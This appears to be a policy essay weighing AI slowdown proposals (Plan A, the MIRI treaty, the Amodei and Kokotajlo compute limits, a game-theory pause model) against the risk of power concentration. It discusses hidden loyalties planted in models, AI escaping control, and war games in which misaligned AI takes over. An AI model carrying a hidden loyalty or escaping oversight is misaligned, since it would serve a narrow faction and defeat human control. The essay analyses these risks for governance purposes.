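Slow adoption protects a country against some coups, since a president can't use a robot army that the military hasn't bought. But governments are also slow to adopt safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of a stalled reform is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology. They admit that the US government is bad at ordinary policymaking, and that it has taken no concrete action on audits and transparency, even though people on both sides of the AI debate support them.

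They also acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. The same is true of a chief executive with sole access to the best model. Adoption has been fastest inside the AI companies, where a hidden loyalty would begin. According to Amodei, models went from hardly being able to program to writing most of the leading companies' software in the four years to 2026.

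Narayanan and Kapoor have shifted on the most important point here, which is whether their reasoning would hold if AI began to improve itself. In the 2025 follow-up they said it would. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says it holds unless there is a discontinuity, and gives self-improving AI as an example. The two now want to measure how close self-improving AI is. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers produced by leading AI agents, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models. They also accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but warn against protecting existing institutions for their own sake.

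Their disagreement with people who want a delay is therefore narrower than it seems, because both sides want better institutions and both would have reason to worry if AI took over AI research. If that happens in 2027, institutions can't count on having decades to improve.

### When waiting makes things worse

Institutions can get worse during a delay. Regulators may lose their best staff to the companies they oversee, as those companies gain money and political influence. Kapoor and Narayanan think decades of added procedures and veto points have already made it harder for the US government to get things done. A delay might also remove the pressure to act, since legislators often respond to incidents and there would be fewer of them.

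Waiting for institutions to be ready can also delay development forever if nobody says what counts as ready. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement calls for scientific consensus and strong public support but gives no figure for either. Someone can always point to a slow court or an understaffed regulator as evidence that institutions aren't ready. Officials also have a reason to wait, because people blame them when something they approved goes wrong but rarely when they approve nothing. For example, patients who die because a treatment came too late rarely know which decision delayed it.

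Kapoor and Narayanan ask people who favour strong restrictions on AI to say in advance where they would stop. It is fair to ask the same of people who favour a delay, because without a stated end point a patient can't tell a careful wait from an indefinite ban.

### What a usable test would specify

A test of readiness should measure what institutions can do, since a government can pass a law or open an office without being able to stop anyone. The tests below are examples, and their exact numbers matter less than setting them in advance.

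| Part of readiness | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Outside access | Independent testers receive a company's strongest internal model within two weeks of its staff, and find a hidden loyalty that another team has planted |
| Incident reporting | In an unannounced drill, a company detects a staged break-in by its own AI and warns the affected government within 72 hours |
| Independent audits | Auditors whom the company did not choose find an unauthorised change to a model's training |
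| Limits on government | Military AI refuses an unlawful order from a simulated president and obeys a court order to shut down |
| Courts and legislatures | A court hears an urgent case about a secret AI system and secures compliance within a week, and a legislative committee sees the same evidence |

The test of whether institutions are ready must name the danger it covers. A company might pass every accident drill while its chief executive has sole control of the best model. Each part of the test also needs its own pass mark, because a high score for prompt incident reports could raise the average enough to hide a fatal weakness, such as a court that the president can ignore.

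Someone other than the companies and officials being examined should judge the results. This could be a body whose members the legislature appoints from several parties for fixed terms, and which must publish its reasons. It would need technical staff who can afford to turn down jobs at the companies they test.

The hardest question is what happens if the institutions miss the deadline. Companies would gain by obstructing the tests if development then resumed automatically, while opponents of AI would gain by obstructing them if the halt continued automatically. A law could make the result depend on who is responsible for the failure. If a company refused access, its own work would stay on hold. If the government had failed to train auditors or staff the court, the hold would lapse after a fixed period, perhaps 18 months, unless the legislature voted publicly to extend it. This would let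 some systems proceed under weak checks, which is a serious drawback, but it would prevent a government from prolonging the wait by doing nothing.

A passing result should also expire. Even a competent regulator can come to rely on the company it oversees, as the aviation agency did before the 737 MAX crashes, and auditors who can find a hidden loyalty in one generation of AI may miss one in the next. The tests would have to be repeated with each major new model, and after any change in the law or in who controls the company.

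Most of these drills can begin now, using existing models and without halting AI development. The first results would show which institutions are failing and roughly how quickly they improve. Legislators could use those results to decide how long a delay would be worthwhile.

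## Whether a slowdown would spread power or concentrate it

Somebody has to enforce a delay, and that gives them power over everyone who wants to build AI. In the online debate about pausing AI, the sceptic who put the chance of extinction at 4 percent thought a pause might slightly reduce that chance, but worried that a government body strong enough to impose one could make the world much less free. The participant who favoured a two-year pause expected a well-timed slowdown to leave power more widely spread.

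The supporter's argument depends on a fast takeoff, which would leave other people little time to notice the risk of a coup and demand safeguards. The supporter thought enforcing a slowdown would add little to the power a few people would hold anyway. An agreement might even spread power, because more people would have to oversee the companies.

The two disagree about facts as well as values. If takeoff would take ten years without intervention, a slowdown creates new government powers and achieves little, but if it would take four months, those powers are probably the smaller danger. The supporter therefore proposed that developers slow down only as much as needed to keep at least two and a half years between AI that can automate AI research and AI far beyond human ability. Companies could keep selling existing systems and making them cheaper in the meantime.

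That condition answers part of the sceptic's worry, because nobody would impose a slowdown on a takeoff that was already slow. But someone would have to measure the speed and decide when to act, and they might not want to give up that authority afterwards. Democratic governments have sometimes kept emergency powers after the emergency ended, which is some reason to take this risk seriously.

### Who gains from different kinds of pause

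Bostrom compares a pause by the leading company, a moratorium by one government and an international ban. Each would shift power towards different people:

| Who pauses | Who would probably gain power | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company | Rivals, who catch up | Executives keep using the unreleased system themselves |
| One government | Officials who grant exemptions, and the military if it has one | Work moves into secret military projects or to other countries |
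| Many governments | The inspectors and the countries that direct them | The ban becomes permanent or its enforcement oppressive |

Bostrom finds a pause by the leading company relatively attractive. It needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, unless the competitor also agrees to stop. But the pause reduces the danger of a coup only if the company itself also stops using the system, including to design its successor.

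A government moratorium could make a coup easier if it exempts national security. Bostrom warns that such an exemption would push AI work from civilian companies into the military, where the public and the legislature see less of it. Lawmakers might well include this exemption, since the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois already exclude lawful federal activity. A president would then have the most advanced AI in the country, while the moratorium kept companies from developing AI that might have matched it.

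An international ban with inspections and no exemptions would avoid that problem. But it would be harder to end, because AI development could not continue anywhere. Bostrom fears that strict enforcement might eventually lead to a kind of global totalitarianism. Weak enforcement would let development continue in the least cooperative countries or in secret programmes. He sees fewer of these risks in a limited agreement, such as one in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

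Bostrom expects that a moratorium would be easier to lift if officials adopted it for technical reasons than if it followed a mass movement against superintelligence. The public support that would give a moratorium democratic legitimacy could therefore also make it hard to end.

A temporary pause can be dangerous too if chipmakers keep producing chips and researchers keep improving their methods. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives the example of a country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 but might be only a month away in 2033 because it would have much more computing power. If the pause then collapsed, whoever restarted first could gain a huge lead before anyone else responded.

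### A plan to reach superintelligence in 2040

The most detailed proposal for slowing down without concentrating power is a scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), also called Plan A. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its authors think that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. They describe the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In their scenario superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the American and Chinese governments delay it to 2040. The main steps are:

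1. In 2029 the United States and China agree to slow down, and they halt AI development for about six months while they set up inspections.
2. They trace existing AI chips through sales records, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both countries can inspect.
3. Companies publish almost everything about how they train AI, so that other companies and countries can catch up.
4. In the early 2030s companies in several countries build stronger AI, under a limit on its abilities that both governments raise together.
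5. In the mid or late 2030s they stop at AI as capable as top human experts, and use it for alignment research.
6. Around 2040, once they are confident that they can align superintelligence, they allow companies to build it. If they aren't confident, they keep waiting.

The slowdown would still feel extremely fast. The plan caps growth at one doubling a year, and in the scenario only 8 percent of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037. Everyone else lives on a "citizens' dividend", a payment from the wealth that AI creates. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, puts the dividend at $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million two years later, after adjusting for the sharp fall in prices.

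The plan reduces power concentration mainly by preventing any company from using AI to dramatically speed up its own research, so a six-month lead stays roughly a six-month lead. Publishing training methods also makes it harder for a president or chief executive to build in a hidden loyalty, because outsiders can see what the developers are rewarding. Kokotajlo compares publication to listing the ingredients on food. He prefers it to audits because a government or company might corrupt a few auditors, and a company could misbehave between audits.

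Publication also helps anyone building AI in secret. The AI Futures Project estimates that about two-thirds of new methods would leak under full transparency, compared with about 14 percent under the strictest secrecy. It accepts the extra leaks because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than secret projects. Alexander reports that the two governments could find about 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo adds that if a small secret project could reach superintelligence in two years, today's biggest companies could presumably do it in months, which would make the present race even more frightening. This is a good reply to people who see secret projects as a reason to keep racing, but it does not make inspections easier.

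### What happens when the two countries disagree

If the agreement collapses, the United States and China can each destroy the data centres that the other has built since signing it, so that nobody can use the extra computing power for a sudden race. New chips might need a regular code from the rival country to keep working. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them without attacking the owner's home territory.

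*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), an online forum critique, objects that the plan hardly explains how countries would settle disputes before they started destroying things. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to learn on the job. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents shout and threaten until Xi Jinping agrees to a mutual ban. The critic points out that international agreements normally exist to replace such bargaining with rules. A Plan A author replied that even bargaining with good information would be better than the present situation, and invited the critic to suggest a better procedure.

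The threat to destroy data centres is also less reliable than nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree for weeks about whether a training run was dangerous. The critic adds that China might use the threat for other purposes if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did. The 80,000 Hours interviewer relayed Tom Davidson's point that a country might get away with cheating because its rival would not want to wreck its own economy by retaliating. Kokotajlo wants retaliation to hurt the retaliating country badly, so that countries use the threat only against something worse. But harm severe enough to prevent petty uses might also deter a country from punishing serious cheating.

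The critic's other main worry is surveillance. When AI does most of a country's work, a government with access to its data centres could see almost everything its citizens do. Plan A allows some use of AI without any stored record, but caps this at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, a common AI chip, worldwide. The cap for use without this privacy is 100 billion, a million times higher. The Plan A author answered that the plan would still work with much more private use, and that governments would have even more scope for surveillance if the race continued. The author thought only a complete shutdown of AI development could claim to pose less of a surveillance threat.

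A reader of the critique argued more generally that for any plan that handles AI safely and spreads power, there is a similar plan that also handles AI safely but leaves power with the governments running it. Those governments would have strong reasons to choose the second kind of plan, such as Plan A without its privacy rules. The AI Futures Project hopes that public access to training records would help voters resist such changes, but the citizens of a dictatorship could do little with that information.

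Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the plan's transparency and competition would not be enough to stop a president determined to become a dictator. He expects the plan to leave power less concentrated than a race would, but doesn't promise that power will be less concentrated than it is today. The plan also leaves most citizens without the bargaining power that comes from work, so a government could stop paying the dividend.

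The end of the scenario raises another problem. Alexander explains that once people trust the AI systems completely, they hand over control of nuclear weapons and other decisive powers, while human leaders keep making everyday policy. If someone orders a coup, the AI refuses. This could protect an elected government very well. But if countries choose their own AI's values, as Alexander expects some would, the same arrangement could permanently protect a dictatorship from its citizens. The plan is meant to prevent lock-in, but it might then lock in whatever regimes existed in 2040.

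### What a scenario can test

A scenario can show whether a plan's parts fit together. To write its scenario, the AI Futures Project had to work out where the chips are, how much computing power a secret project could hide and what happens if a treaty fails. That exposed the problem of stored-up computing power, which a simple call for a pause might have left out.

A scenario can't show that people would behave as its authors want. Plan A assumes that the American government makes wise choices, but has other countries follow their own interests. Its authors give the plan, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo estimates that even if governments adopted it, the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15 percent. These are personal guesses, so they are better evidence of how worried the authors are than of how large the risk is.

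The project has also run about 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. In most of them, nobody slows down until it is too late. In around ten games, the United States and China started out intending to make a deal like Plan A, and these went much better on average. That supports the view that an agreement would help if countries wanted one, though the organisers designed both the plan and the games. It isn't evidence that countries will want an agreement.

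The failures may be more informative. In a version that limited computing power but left research secret, the players made little progress on alignment, and then a new administration abandoned the limits. Misaligned AI took over, which Kokotajlo recalls happening about twice. In another game the AI systems were aligned, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi. The players had slowed AI down and made it obedient, but they had not prevented a small group from taking control. Anyone judging a plan only by technical safety would miss that failure.

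### A treaty that stops instead of slowing down

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, proposed a stricter agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty would stop progress before AI could automate AI research, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing systems.

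The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about four times as much computation. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which were together worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban some research into better algorithms, and inspectors would use interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance.

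Plan A tries to prevent power concentration by letting many companies build very powerful AI while keeping any one of them from getting far ahead. Under the treaty, nobody gets such AI, so a would-be dictator lacks the machines to replace soldiers and officials. Kokotajlo concedes that a complete shutdown might prevent power concentration better than Plan A.

But enforcing the treaty would require control over smaller groups of chips and over what researchers may study. The United States and China would be the only initial members of the treaty's executive council. Scher and colleagues accept that this creates some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the risk is smaller than on the present course. The council could add members later, but keeping it small makes the rules easier to change, so other countries might have little say for a long time.

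The AI Futures Project prefers its own plan, Plan A, mainly because it expects any agreement to break down eventually. Alexander points to New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. If an AI agreement lasts ten years, Plan A is meant to have solved the alignment problem by then, while a ban might have achieved little. But treaties need time to build trust and inspection systems, and even a ban that lasted only ten years would give legislatures and courts ten years to prepare.

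In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one contributor to the scenario suggests a possible compromise: restrict the supply of chips instead of trying to stop improvements in algorithms. The contributor thinks this might delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many cases. Governments would have fewer chips to guard, and if the agreement collapsed, nobody could restart with a large stockpile. It would also require less control over what researchers say to each other. Another reader wanted to restrict algorithms instead, with criminal penalties for sharing advanced methods, because a sufficiently efficient algorithm might run on ordinary hardware. If that reader is right, an agreement based mainly on counting chips will not work for long.

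### If responsible developers stop

A common objection to all these plans is that if responsible developers slow down, worse ones will take the lead. Roussel and colleagues cite an example from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Shortly after the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition in 2025, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment.

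This argument holds only if the rival would reach superintelligence even if the leader stopped, and would use it worse than the leader would. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Kokotajlo argues that much of China's progress comes from copying American methods, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Both may be right, since a Chinese company could catch up within six months and then advance more slowly with nobody ahead of it to copy.

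The argument also assumes that the leader will stay responsible after winning. Almost every competitor considers itself more trustworthy than its rivals, and a race gives each reasons to skip safeguards. In one war game, AI systems at several companies warned that they could not safely align their successors, and the executives ordered them to go faster because competitors might win. A lead over a foreign dictator also doesn't protect citizens from their own president. Nuclear weapons are of little use in domestic politics, as Kokotajlo points out, but superintelligence would be useful in almost any struggle for power.

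### When stopping is in a country's interest

Roussel and colleagues use game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, to ask when a country would pause out of self-interest. Their model has two countries, a leader and a follower, and each chooses to race or to pause, which means developing AI slowly with full safety precautions. A country that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance that its AI escapes control.

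Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the winner takes everything, and if W is 0, both countries do equally well. When AI escapes control, both countries get −C, so a larger C means a worse catastrophe. If the other country pauses, pausing is the better choice when:

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × q − 1

Here s is 0.85, the chance that a racing winner keeps control. The chance that the country would lose if both made the same choice is q, and σ measures uncertainty about who will win. If the other country races, pausing is harder to justify, and the condition becomes:

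C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^((1 − s)/σ) − 1) × q − 1

The formulas give these thresholds:

| Situation | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, winner takes all (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal rivals, smaller prize (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal rivals, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | Any | 1.4 |
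| Follower with a 12% chance of winning (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In a winner-takes-all race between two equally matched countries, both race if C is below 1.6. If C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, each wants to pause only if the other does, so the outcome depends on trust, as in the stag hunt that Landemore and Tang describe. A smaller prize for winning makes pausing easier to justify, so an agreement to share medicines and let other countries catch up could help to stop a race as well as spread power.

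When rivals are unequal, the leader may be willing to pause while the follower is not. If C is 2, the leader pauses even when the follower races, and the follower takes the opportunity to race. But Kokotajlo expects the country that is falling behind to want a deal more than the leader does. The predictions differ partly because a follower that pauses in the game still has only a 12 percent chance of winning, whereas Plan A would let it catch up.

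China may not think it needs such an offer. Kokotajlo suspects that its leaders believe time is on their side and don't yet take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously. *Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI at roughly eight months, and notes that China is ahead in batteries, robots and electricity production. American export controls on chips may also have made an agreement harder. The controls lead to smuggling, and if the Chinese government doesn't know where its chips are, it can't prove it has stopped using them.

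The game greatly simplifies the situation by assuming that countries choose only once, a pause removes the danger completely, and nobody can cheat. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing international summits and new safety institutes as evidence. The summits and institutes show concern, but a government can sign a summit declaration without giving up anything. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

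The model also treats any safe victory as a success for the whole country, even if it leaves one person in control. If the danger of a coup at home halved the value of winning (an extension that is not in the paper), the threshold for a mutual pause between equal rivals in a winner-take-all race would fall from 1.6 to 0.8. A president who expects to end up in control may not see winning as any less valuable, so citizens can have good reason to want an agreement that their leader would refuse.

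### The slowdown proposals of 2026

Many of the people asking for slower AI development in 2026 were helping to set its pace. In *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies requested tools that would slow automated AI research. Such research is the right target for preventing a sudden lead, but the statement did not settle who would control the tools. Employees know more than most people about what their companies are building. They also have an interest in rules that bind every competitor, since their jobs may depend on their company keeping up.

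Amodei's September call for slower progress won support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Amodei's November essay proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block dangerous training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

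That wait would directly slow the process that could turn a small lead into a huge one. It would also give evaluators time to look for hidden loyalties, if the law required it. But it would not stop executives from using the new model for other purposes in the meantime, and 90 days is too short for a legislature to respond. A law that applied only to American companies would let Chinese companies close part of the gap, which might spread power between countries but would worry anyone who shares Amodei's fear of authoritarian states.

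David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would shape regulation to suit themselves, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford assessments that might ruin a small one, and Anthropic would gain if the rules froze the current ranking of AI companies. But Sacks has interests too, since he speaks for an administration that wants to win the AI race and has kept its own arrangements for testing models secret.

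Whether a proposal is regulatory capture depends partly on whom it slows most. Kokotajlo suggests letting the largest AI companies use only about 20 percent of their computing power for research and training, down from perhaps half today, and leaving the rest for customers. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent. The limit would slow the leading companies most and let smaller ones catch up, so it would be hard to describe as a favour to Anthropic. Because it would also give the government new authority over the companies, Kokotajlo wants the Supreme Court or a committee of Congress to oversee how the president uses that authority. He now thinks the United States should adopt such rules before it asks China to match them.
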